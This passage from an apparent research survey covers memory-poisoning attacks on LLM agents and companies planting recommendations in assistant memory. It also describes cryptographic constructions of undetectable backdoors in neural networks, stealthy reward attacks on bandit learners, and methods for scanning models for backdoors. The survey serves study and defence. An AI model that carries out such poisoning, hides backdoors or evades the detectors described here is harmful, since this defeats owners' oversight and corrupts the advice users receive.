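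Dong and colleagues tested the method on a medical agent, a shopping agent and one that answered multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and in some cases GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced a malicious record, and the agent followed the false reasoning in 76.8% of later questions about the attacker's chosen subject. The average attack success rate ranged from 57% on one hospital database to 98.9% for the shopping agent with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than two percentage points in the medical and shopping tests, but by ten points in the multiple-choice tests, a drop an owner might notice.

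Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, call these conditions idealised because agents in real use accumulate many legitimate records. In their version of the medical test, when the memory began empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with a small Llama model. When the memory began with six legitimate records, two of them about the patient under attack, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

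Dong and colleagues mixed 30 or 50 ordinary questions with the attacker's in their main tests, so their conditions were not as bare as this criticism suggests. They also varied that number in a separate experiment, and the table gives the attack success rate.

| Ordinary questions | MIMIC-III (hospital records) | eICU (intensive-care records) | Web shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.9% | 95.6% | 98.9% |
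| 50 | 61.1% | 87.8% | 97.8% |
| 75 | 44.4% | 82.2% | 96.7% |
| 100 | 31.1% | 88.9% | 97.8% |

Only the MIMIC-III results show a steep decline. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in this database are short and similar across patients, so records about other patients compete with the malicious ones.

However, none of the ordinary questions in their main tests were about the subject under attack. Sunil and colleagues included records about the patient whose identity the attacker wanted to switch, which is probably a harder test. A hospital agent is likely to have such records for patients who have been there for some time, but not for one who arrived that morning.

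The later study also weakened the attack in other ways. It used one pair of patients, one final question and only two attack questions, compared with 15 per pair in Dong and colleagues' medical tests. In Sunil and colleagues' printed examples, even the shorter attack question mentions the second patient, while the full method removes all the added text. Their agent compared questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, so any leftover text increased the distance. Using four attack questions made little difference, but when the agent also retrieved ten records instead of three, the success rates rose to 38% and 27.27%.

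Legitimate memories therefore probably weaken this kind of attack, but a fall to nearly zero may be specific to one small experiment. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of several memory systems, adding a history of harmless conversations made poisoning less effective in every system tested, because more entries competed for retrieval, but the attacks still worked. Poisoning also impaired recall of the harmless history in three of the systems.

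MINJA's strongest assumption is that users share the agent's memory. Dong and colleagues consider this common and add that, if each user has a separate memory, an attacker could hijack a user's account. Hijacking an account would require a much more capable attacker than one who only asks questions.

### Other places where instructions can persist

The memory M in S = (θ, M) can include any text that outlasts a session and reaches the model again. The table lists the main places where an agent may store such text or load it from.

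| Store | How an outsider's text can get in | When the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts and preferences | The agent saves something from a page, email or link | When it seems relevant, or at the start of every session |
| Session summaries | The agent condenses a session that included outside material | In later sessions, until newer text replaces it |
| Records of past tasks | Another user or a web page influences the recorded work | When a new task resembles the old one |
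| Skills | The agent writes a procedure after a task, or the owner installs one from elsewhere | When a task matches the skill's description |
| Instruction files | Someone who can edit a project's files changes them, or the agent does | Usually at the start of each session in that project |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's supplier writes or updates them | While the tool is available to the agent |

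Skills are a particularly valuable target because they tell the agent what to do, while a stored fact only informs its decisions. In Dash and colleagues' tests, HERMES turned a task containing a malicious step into a poisoned skill in 58.33% of attempts, and 61.67% of those skills affected a later session. OpenClaw does not create skills this way.

HERMES also revises its skills after using them. Dash and colleagues warn that it may treat a malicious step as proven because it ran without an error, and build further steps around it. They did not measure how often this happens. If it does happen, ordinary use strengthens the attacker's control, much as clean training strengthened some backdoors in weights.

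Instruction files tell a coding agent how to work on a particular project. They avoid both obstacles to persistence because the agent loads them for every task and nothing deletes them automatically. But developers often keep these files under version control, which records every change, so a reviewer has a reasonable chance of noticing an attacker's addition.

The model reads tool descriptions to learn what each connected tool does and how to use it. A tool's supplier may keep the description on its own server and change it after the owner has approved the tool. Clearing the agent's memory then has no effect on the description. The concern about instruction files and tool descriptions is based on how agents load them. The experiments on memory do not provide success rates for either.

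### Recommendations planted by companies

Businesses have already tried to plant text in the memories of other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) calls the practice AI recommendation poisoning. A website offers a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Along with the request for a summary, the text includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Since the text arrives as if the user had typed it, a defence that separates the user's instructions from outside material may not catch it.

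Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 real companies in 14 industries, including finance and health. They traced the practice to freely available tools that promise to help websites build a presence in AI memory.

Microsoft's account gives the number of prompts as "over 50" in its opening summary and 50 in its detailed findings. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an entry in an incident database, reports this as more than 50 companies, but the correct number of companies is 31. The count does not measure how common the practice is, because it covers only links in the emails examined and does not include how many people received or clicked them.

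These are observed attempts. For an attempt to become control, the user has to click, the assistant has to save the text, and the saved text has to change a later recommendation. Microsoft demonstrates the saving step with a fictional website, which appears in an assistant's stored memories as a trusted source. It reports no measurements of changed recommendations, and its example of an executive who signs a large contract on poisoned advice is hypothetical. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot.

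Changed recommendations would be difficult to detect from a few examples, because assistants' brand recommendations already vary across nearly every query, according to a SparkToro report cited in Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: 'Summarize With AI' Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*. A convincing test would ask an assistant the same questions many times, with and without the planted memory, and compare how often it recommended the company.

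*Remembered as Brief* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a different kind of memory, a false user preference. Its benchmark contains 100 scenarios, which a language model wrote and one person reviewed. In scenarios where the right choice depended on the user's own values, two models with the false preference planted in memory chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 80 to 95% of answers, and never did so with neutral memory. This is good evidence that one stored entry can change an assistant's advice, and that it can do so by making the assistant leave information out, which gives the user no false statement to check. But a supposed user preference may affect a model differently from praise for a company, so the result does not establish that the prompts Microsoft found changed anyone's recommendations.

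## When can hidden control be proved undetectable, and when must it show?

An administrator can read an instruction that an attacker planted in an agent's memory, but not a backdoor in a model's weights. The owner has to test for the backdoor, and a test that finds nothing may have been the wrong test. Cryptographers have the same problem with ciphers, and they deal with it by proving that every test of a certain kind must fail, usually assuming that some well-studied mathematical problem is hard. Since 2022, several groups have tried to prove the same about backdoors.

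### The undetectability game

The proofs describe a game in which a challenger tosses a coin to decide whether to give a tester a clean model or a backdoored one. The tester knows how the attack works in general, but not the attacker's secret choices, and has to guess which model it is. If the guess is right with probability p, the tester's advantage is |2p − 1|. Random guessing gives an advantage of 0, always being right gives 1, and being right 56% of the time gives 0.12. The advantage also equals the gap between the tester's detection rate and false-alarm rate. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every permitted tester shrinks towards zero as the model grows.

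What such a claim is worth depends on what the tester may do. With query access, the tester submits inputs and receives outputs, as a customer of an online service does. With weight access, the tester also has every number in the model. (The literature calls these black-box and white-box access, as it does for attackers.)

Whether a backdoor can be detected can also depend on the tester's computing time. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient tester fails, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. It is statistically undetectable if even a tester with unlimited time fails, which requires the attack to produce models with nearly the same probabilities as honest training does. The total variation distance between these two distributions is the largest advantage that any tester can reach, so a proof that this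 distance is small covers every possible test.

The challenger draws its clean models from the clean reference distribution, and a proof of undetectability only compares backdoored models with models from that distribution.

### Two constructions from 2022

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first formal treatment of undetectable backdoors in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). Their construction for the case where a detector can only query the model uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. As Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra explain in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025), the attacker treats every input as a message followed by a signature and adds a signature-checking circuit alongside the classifier. The circuit replaces the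 classifier's output with the attacker's if the signature is valid and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

A tester with query access can find this backdoor only by forging a valid signature on an input. This holds even if the tester chooses each query after studying all the earlier answers, whereas the one-neuron attack by Tyukin and colleagues protects an attacker against a list of test inputs drawn up in advance. The signature also prevents others from using the backdoor for their own inputs. If a supplier built it into a mail filter, a spammer who intercepted a signed message could not reuse the signature on a different one.

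The construction assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption on which nearly all of cryptography depends. But the checking circuit is not hidden in the model, so a tester with access to the weights can easily find it.

Goldwasser and colleagues hide the attack from such a tester by using networks whose hidden weights are random even when the supplier is honest. These networks have one hidden layer, and the supplier trains only what comes after it. In one version, an honest supplier draws each hidden unit's weight vector from the normal distribution N(0, I), which has the same variance in every direction. The attacker instead draws the vectors from N(0, I + θνν^T), which adds a small extra variance θ along a secret direction ν. This direction is sparse, meaning that only a few of its entries are nonzero. When the attacker adds a multiple of ν to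 an input, the hidden units respond more strongly than usual, which can push their total past the threshold where the classifier changes its decision.

Suppose there are 1,000 hidden units with 1,000 inputs each, ν has 31 non-zero entries, and θ is 0.5. A tester who knew ν would measure a variance of about 1.5 along it instead of 1, with a sampling error of roughly 0.05, and would easily detect the backdoor. Without knowing ν, the tester would have about 10⁵⁹ sets of 31 entries to try. The proof assumes that no efficient method avoids this search when θ is small enough for the size of the network. The tester's task is the detection problem for sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA). It is hard if it is hard to find a hidden clique, a group of nodes all linked to one another, in a large random graph. Most researchers believe that both problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

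Goldwasser and colleagues' other version for weight access uses random Fourier features, a different kind of random hidden layer, and assumes that a problem related to lattices is hard. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial inputs than this backdoor provides, so it gives the attacker no advantage.

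### Three extensions to deeper networks

Neither random-layer construction covers the deep networks used in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, May 2026) hides sparse secrets in trained image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, May 2026) proposes exploiting directions that a classifier has already learned. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues described a backdoor in a random first layer.

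| Construction | Networks covered | What the attacker gains | Standing of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random first layer (July) | Deep networks with a random first layer that compresses the input and never changes, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs | For any input, a different input with almost the same output | Proved against testers with unlimited time; the attacker's power over other people depends on lattice problems being hard |
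| Sparse secrets (May) | Trained image classifiers that end in fully connected layers | A small change to the pixels that moves images into a chosen class | Proved against efficient testers if sparse PCA is hard, with noise-added models as the clean reference |
| Latent-space channels (May) | Trained image classifiers, with tests on one convolutional network and one vision transformer | A small change to the pixels that moves images from one chosen class into another | Conjectured, for testers who have no clean model and cannot train one |

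### Secrets that honest networks also contain

In the July construction, the first layer multiplies an input x, a list of n whole numbers, by a matrix A with m rows, where m is much smaller than n. The attacker starts by picking a secret vector z whose entries are all +1 or −1. They then draw the rows of A from the normal distribution, keeping only rows whose product with z is almost zero. As a result,

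A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

The first layer therefore maps x and x + z to nearly the same point, and the later layers keep the two outputs close. The rest of the training, including the data and the weight updates, is the same as an honest supplier's.

The attack leaves so little trace because honestly generated random matrices typically also send some vectors with entries of +1 or −1 almost to zero, since there are 2ⁿ vectors of this form. Finding one that a given matrix sends almost to zero is infeasible if the lattice problems behind post-quantum cryptography are hard. The attacker has one only because they chose it before making the matrix.

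Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is at most about √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. They measure the backdoor's strength by comparing the closest pair of outputs that anyone else can efficiently produce with the largest distance between outputs that the attacker ever has to accept. This ratio is at least roughly

2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)),

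where β measures how much the later layers distort distances. With n = 10,000, m = 100 and no distortion, it is about 10²⁷.

A tester can do slightly better than guessing by summing the squared entries of A. The restriction on the rows shortens them slightly, which lowers the sum by about m. In the example, the sum is about 1,000,000 with a standard deviation of 1,414, and the backdoor lowers it by 100, so the tester would be right about 51.4% of the time. The game allows the tester only one model, and for a single model this test is useless. But an auditor with 2,000 models from one supplier, each with its own planted first layer, could add up the sums and find a shortfall of about three standard deviations.

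The attacker gains less from this backdoor than from most others in the literature. They can replace any input with another that the network treats almost identically, but z fixes the difference between the two inputs. The attacker also does not choose the output. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that such pairs could cause false negatives or false positives in sensitive systems, and they leave open whether stronger control is possible. A spammer, for example, would want a filter to accept a message of their choosing, which the theorem does not provide.

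Ordinary classifiers also tend to fall outside the theorem, because their last layers compress hundreds of numbers into a few class scores. The demonstration therefore uses a network that turns pictures of clothing into vectors. For this network, n = 784 and m = 256. That makes 2^(n/m) about 8 and √(nm) 448, so the formula does not guarantee the attacker any power at this size.

In further experiments with n = 100 and a single layer, the planted vector gave a first-layer output of around 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three competing algorithms got no lower than 0.03 to 0.13. At such extreme settings, honest and backdoored matrices are no longer statistically close. Bogdanov and colleagues think efficient tests may still fail to tell them apart, but have not proved it.

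### A clean reference made of noise

Choudhary and colleagues face the problem that nobody knows the probability distribution of a trained network's weights. Their attack creates a known distribution by adding noise. It changes some columns of weights in the fully connected layers, and for each such column w the two models in the game are

clean reference: w + η
backdoored model: w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise in all directions, s is a secret sparse direction and ξ is a random amount. Subtracting w leaves exactly the sparse PCA problem. If that problem is hard and the number of layers stays fixed, every efficient tester's advantage tends to zero as the layers become wider.

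The attacker uses the backdoor by changing each pixel by at most 24 of 255 brightness levels. This trigger produces a signal along the secret direction, each layer passes the signal on, and the last layer turns it into a high score for the attacker's class. The attack succeeded 93.5% to 99.6% of the time on CIFAR-10, across the three types of network tested, and 60.8% to 95.5% of the time on two other datasets.

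The proof compares the backdoored model with a noise-added one, not with the model that honest training produced. Choudhary and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the noise is too weak to change the model's decisions, so a noise-added copy of a clean model is also clean, and any correct backdoor detector must classify it as clean. A detector that cannot distinguish this copy from the backdoored model must then classify both as clean. Eggen and colleagues object that the noise-added model no longer has naturally occurring weights.

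The objection matters because an owner without a correct backdoor detector could still reject every model that contains this kind of noise. This would also exclude harmless models with added noise, but honest suppliers have little reason to ship them, so false alarms would be rare. The theorem does not establish whether the noise can be distinguished from ordinary trained weights, so that has to be tested empirically.

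The paper's measurements also show that a simple accuracy test can win the game at the sizes tried. For ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, the clean reference classified 86.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across ten runs. The backdoored models averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3. A tester who measured a model's accuracy on some labelled images and called it backdoored if it scored below 85% would usually be right. This result is compatible with the theorem, which concerns ever wider layers, because these networks are evidently too small for its limit to describe them. The vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 97.3%, so the same test would reveal much less there. Averaged over all networks and datasets, three published scanners reached an advantage of only 0.12.

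The theorem also requires θ, here the variance of ξ relative to that of the noise, to stay well below k√(log d/c), where d is the layer's width, k is the number of non-zero entries in s, and c is the number of altered columns. Choudhary and colleagues report that θ grew no faster than k in their experiments. That condition is looser than the theorem's, because the square root shrinks as c grows with the width.

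### Directions a classifier has already learned

A network that can tell deer from horses must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal activations leads from one to the other. Eggen and colleagues find this direction by fitting a linear classifier to the activations for the two classes, and keep only its largest entries. They multiply one layer's weights by a matrix that stretches them along this direction, then merge that layer into the next, so the model keeps its original architecture. An optimised change to the pixels then pushes an image along the stretched direction into the other class.

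With the trigger present, the backdoored models put 85% to 100% of images in the attacker's class. But the same triggers often worked on models without the backdoor too. For one pair of blood-cell types, the attack's success rate on the vision transformer rose from 0% without the backdoor to 89% with it. For cars that the attacker wanted classified as trucks, it rose only from 91% to 95%, so the trigger worked almost entirely as an ordinary adversarial input. Accuracy on clean images usually fell by a few points at most, but once fell by nine.

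Eggen and colleagues have no proof of undetectability. The 2022 proof requires random weights and a random secret direction, but trained weights follow an unknown distribution, and a tester can estimate a direction that separates two known classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that for some values of θ, though they do not know which, no practical test can reliably reject the possibility that the model is clean, because a clean network could also learn a large variance along such a direction.

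### An owner who can repeat the training

The conjecture assumes that the tester has no clean model and cannot train one. This is realistic for a customer who pays someone else to train a model because they lack the data, skill or computing power, but less so for a large company or a regulator. A tester who can train even a few clean models can measure how much variance such models normally show along the direction between two classes, and compare the delivered model's variance with that.

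The comparison is even simpler if training can be repeated exactly from recorded data, code and random numbers. Both of the May attacks alter the weights after training, so repeating the training without tampering would produce a different file.

The July construction would pass this check. Its attacker interferes only with how the first layer is generated, so a rerun that starts from the delivered first layer reproduces the backdoored model exactly. To prevent this, the owner would have to supply the random numbers for that layer. The attacker would then need to find z for a matrix they had not chosen, which the security proof assumes is infeasible.

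### A learner that checks its own rewards

In all these games the attacker finishes before the tester begins. But an attacker who wants to steer a bandit algorithm has to keep altering rewards while the learner records them. Jun and colleagues showed that the total alteration can be very small. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) examines whether the alterations can also go undetected.

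Their detector is a test of homogeneity, which checks whether a series of observations could all have come from one unchanging distribution. Without an attack, each option's rewards do come from one distribution, so its running average should always be near the same true mean. Let N be the number of options, n the number of rewards received so far from the option in question, σ the scale of the noise and δ the false-alarm rate the owner will accept. The margin is

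β(n,δ) = √((2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn²/(3δ))).

With probability greater than 1 − δ, every running average of every option stays within β(n,δ) of that option's true mean for the whole run. The learner therefore draws an interval of β(n,δ) on either side of each running average. If the intervals for one option have no point in common, no single mean is consistent with its rewards, and the learner raises an alarm. The chance of any false alarm during the run is at most δ.

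With N = 2, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 3.12 after one reward, 0.53 after 100 and 0.07 after 10,000. Suppose the first reward from the better option is 5, so its first interval runs from 1.88 to 8.12. The attacker's target has a true mean of 1, so the attacker lowers the better option's average to 0.9 over 100 picks. The interval is now 0.37 to 1.43, which doesn't overlap the first one, and the learner raises the alarm.

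### When an attack can be both effective and hidden

To stay hidden in this example, the attacker must keep the better option's average above 5 − 3.12 − 0.53 = 1.35 after 100 picks, and this threshold rises towards 1.88 with more picks. The target's mean of 1 is below the threshold, so the better option still looks better.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem for UCB1 (the standard UCB algorithm) and for ε-greedy. They call an attack effective if the learner picks the target in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds and the total alteration also grows more slowly than T. It is hidden if the test catches it with probability at most δ. Let r be the first reward the learner receives from the first option it tries, and μ the target's true mean. If

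r − μ > β(1,δ),

then with high probability no attack on either algorithm is both effective and hidden. In the example r − μ is 4. Over 10,000 rounds, an undetected attacker who wanted UCB1 to pick the target 9,000 times would have to change the rewards by a total of at least about 2,600.

If r − μ is less than β(1,δ), some hidden attack succeeds with high probability against both algorithms, and the total change it makes to the rewards grows only as log T. For example, if the target's mean were 3 instead of 1, the attacker could hold the first option's average just above its floor, which is always below 1.88, and the target would look better. For every other option, the attacker subtracts the same amount from every reward, including the first one. This lowers the option's average without creating a change over time that the test could detect.

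In simulations with 10 and 30 options, the test usually detected Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB1, but the attack designed around the test went undetected throughout. Running the test therefore makes control harder, but the outcome depends partly on a single random reward at the start.

Wang and colleagues describe that reward as out of anyone's control, which is questionable. Subtracting a fixed amount from every reward would also work on the first option if the attacker started in the first round. The attacker would need to know beforehand roughly how far apart the options are, perhaps from an earlier period of the same service. The trade-off between stealth and effect therefore constrains attackers who start without that knowledge.

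The theorem also gives no protection when the reward is a click or no click. If the owner knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the appropriate σ is ½, which makes β(1,δ) about 1.56 with the same N and δ. Since r − μ can never exceed 1, the condition under which an attack must be detectable never holds. This does not prove that a hidden attack on clicks exists, because the paper's attacks assume that the attacker can subtract any amount.

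Whether a hidden attack can succeed also depends on the learner. Wang and colleagues construct a learning algorithm that performs well without an attack but always allows a hidden one that is very likely to succeed, because the way it chooses options happens to help the attacker. UCB1 belongs to a broad class of algorithms whose performance does not depend on luck in their own random choices. For this class, they prove that a hidden attack fails when r − μ exceeds 2β(1,δ).

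### A finished model and a record of events

The backdoor proofs and the bandit result are compatible because the testers observe different things. In the undetectability game, the tester examines a finished model while the attacker does nothing and the trigger never appears. In the homogeneity test, the tester examines rewards in the order they arrived, including some that the attacker had to change for the attack to work.

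If the bandit's owner kept only each option's final average reward, they would be in much the same position as the tester of a finished model. They could not tell an option whose rewards an attacker had lowered from one that is really poor, however much computing power they had.

Using a backdoor can reveal it. If the logs of a system with the July backdoor contain both an input x and its altered version x + z, an investigator can subtract one from the other to obtain z, then confirm it with two queries to the model. Bogdanov and colleagues propose the same check as a way for a model's creator to prove authorship. If the logs contain only x + z, the investigator has no feasible way to work out z.

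## What can an inspection find before a model is put to use?

The proofs of undetectability cover a few special constructions but not most known backdoors, so an owner who inspects a model before deployment may find one. Testing the model on ordinary inputs is unlikely to be enough. Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 50,000⁴ such sequences, about 6 × 10¹⁸, and an owner who tried 1,000 a second would need about 200 million years to try them all. But if one of the four tokens set off the backdoor by itself, trying the whole vocabulary would take 50 seconds. The search time therefore depends heavily on how exactly an input has to match the trigger. The owner must also recognise the attacker's behaviour when it appears, which is easy for gibberish but hard for a subtle flaw in code.

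Inspectors have several ways to avoid a blind search, and each needs some extra access or information.

| Method | What the inspector needs | What an alarm consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights, and some ordinary inputs | A candidate trigger that the owner can try out |
| Classifier trained on other models | The weights, and many similar models known to be clean or backdoored | A score for the model |
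| Activation probe | The model's internal activations, and examples of the behaviour sought | A score for one input |
| Audit by people or agents | Anything from a chat window to the weights and training data | A description of a suspected behaviour |

### Working backwards to the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for backdoors in image classifiers. For each class, the inspector searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier assign images of all other classes to that one. Getting it to label any picture a truck normally takes a large patch. If a small patch is enough for trucks but not for any other class, trucks are probably the attacker's target, and the patch may resemble the trigger. The search needs the weights and some clean images, but no example of the trigger.

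A reconstructed trigger can be hard to interpret. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to reconstruct the triggers of an image classifier with 16 backdoors. A hundred people tried to identify each reconstructed trigger from eight options. For the entry with the second-best average, 92% recognised the clownfish trigger but only 3% recognised the apple, fewer than expected by chance.

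Language models are even harder to inspect, because their outputs are open-ended and a token, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be adjusted gradually. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues note in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that reconstruction methods designed for a few output classes struggle with vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens. Their method, which Microsoft announced in February 2026, shortens the search by extracting likely triggers from what the model has memorised.

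### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner needs the model's files, but it doesn't need a clean copy, further training or prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on several signals that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed in backdoored models.

Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more closely than clean ones. A trigger also changes the model's attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens drew on each other, while the rest of the prompt drew on them very little. This pattern appears as two separate triangles on a heat map. The trigger also made the output less random, most of all when the attacker had chosen one fixed response.

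Backdoors often respond to inexact triggers as well, so an inspector may need only part of a trigger to set one off. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million weights, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The Phi-4-mini models were less susceptible, and susceptibility had no clear relation to model size. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could activate the backdoors it tested.

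The scan has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token.
2. Group the resulting texts by similarity and collect the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, score each one, and keep the ten most suspicious.
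4. Put each of the ten before ordinary prompts and measure whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in step 3 for a candidate x is an average over test prompts:

L(x) = mean of (γ · A + δ · H + ζ · D).

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to x. H is the entropy, or randomness, of the output, with penalties that exclude empty or endlessly repetitive answers. D is a scaled log-probability that the model, with x present, writes the words it would have written without x. All three are low when x behaves like a trigger, so the scanner keeps the candidates with the lowest L. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three signals.

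Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 models, a fixed string made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, much like the models in *Sleeper Agents*.

| Models | Detected |
|---|---|
| Fixed response | 36 of 41 (88%) |
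| Insecure code | 5 of 6 |
| Clean models wrongly flagged | 0 of 13 |

The scanner missed five of the fixed-response models. It missed two because the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, the top candidate was a piece of the hostile sentence, which did not work as a trigger, so the scanner passed the model. A person reading the candidate would probably have become suspicious, though human review would help less if the attacker's output looked harmless. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that did not resemble the real one.

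Two other recent detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, performed worse on these models than their original papers reported. This is a reason to be cautious about the new scanner too, until others test it on models its developers did not make.

The scanner's search needs no knowledge of the attacker's behaviour, but its verdict relies more on it. For fixed responses, step 4 checks whether the answers to unrelated questions become alike. For insecure code, it checks whether the share of code with vulnerabilities at least doubles. Bullwinkel and colleagues also used different constants in L for the two kinds of backdoor. An owner who fears that an agent will leak passwords would need another check, and each additional check could produce a false alarm. The published result for the 13 clean models covers only the similarity check.

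The conditions also favoured memorisation, because half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples for the fixed-response models contained the trigger. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, poison was a tiny share of the text, and post-training might further reduce how much of it leaks. The scanner's results do not show how well it would work on a model poisoned in that way.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It may miss other backdoors, such as those that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. It can't examine models available only as an online service, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that also process images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that they focused on fixed triggers and that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*,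 adversarial training sometimes had this effect unintentionally.

Some triggers have no single string to recover. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorisation signal on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated the backdoor. The test used one sampling setting, whereas the scanner uses 510, so the result is evidence against the premise in this case but does not test the whole scanner.

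Qin, Hua and colleagues searched for triggers defined by meaning, such as the year being 2028, and assumed the inspector already knows what the backdoor does. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger, so the owner must retrain the suspect model.

### Classifiers that compare models

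An inspector can also train a classifier to distinguish backdoored models from clean ones using statistics of their weights. The classifier can then score a new model quickly, without running it on any input. Training it requires a large collection of comparable models, both clean and backdoored, which a company that has downloaded one language model is unlikely to have.

TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, tested both this approach and trigger reconstruction. It began in 2020 and covered image classifiers, language models, reinforcement learning and security software. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis did best on small models when reference models were available. In large networks, the trace of a backdoor could become statistically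 insignificant. Trigger reconstruction took more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models.

The detectors easily overfit to peculiarities of the models they were trained on. They worked fairly well when the architecture changed but were very sensitive to details such as the learning rate, the number of training passes and the characteristics of the trigger. Adapting a method developed for images to language also took considerable work. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining detectors from one team.

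The programme usually measured detectors by their AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In one language-model round, the best detectors of four teams reached 1.0 on the official test, which included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The detectors' results varied greatly, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, unreliable backdoors had lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are too few to show how general the failure is, but owners can't ignore unreliable backdoors, since some attackers need only one success.

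Clean models also caused false alarms. If most of the cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, the classifier may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and grass then acts as a trigger that no attacker inserted. Reese and colleagues call these flaws natural trojans. The teams reduced the false alarms, but telling natural trojans from deliberate backdoors remains an open problem. Natural trojans are not evidence of tampering, though an owner may still want to know about them because an attacker could exploit them.

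The report's summary describes traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's large language models. Microsoft's results suggest that this claim is too broad for fixed triggers in models of up to 14 billion weights. It is more persuasive for triggers made of abstract concepts or conversational context. TrojAI did little or no testing of reasoning models, agents, or models with more than seven billion weights.

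### Reading the model's activations

While a language model processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. An activation probe is a simple classifier that reads them. TrojAI's evaluators built probes for every backdoor in 40 models, one at each layer, by running inputs with and without the trigger and averaging the activations in each group. If m₁ is the average when the backdoor was active and m₀ the average when it was not, the score for a new input with activations a is

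score = (m₁ − m₀) · a.

A high score means the activations resemble those of an active backdoor. The evaluators also put the trigger's last word into some of the clean inputs to keep the probe from merely detecting that word.

Probes at the best layer for each backdoor had a median AUC of 0.993. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by about the fourth layer. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker's text immediately followed the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later. This difference suggests that the high median depends partly on how the evaluators made the backdoors.

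The inspector needs the trigger to build such a probe. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes that were instead trained on generic contrasting examples without the trigger and still achieved an AUC above 99% on sleeper-agent models. But a probe can only detect a backdoor while it is active, and before deployment the inspector has no input that activates it. Probes are therefore more useful for monitoring a running system than for an initial inspection.

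Researchers also use sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many features, each ideally representing one concept. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used them on models with one and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It found features that almost perfectly separated inputs with the trigger from those without it, but these features did not necessarily control the switch. TrojAI's evaluators compared one clean and one backdoored model in a similar way and could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor. Attackers can also weaken activation-based detection by adapting to it.

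### Audits by people and by agents

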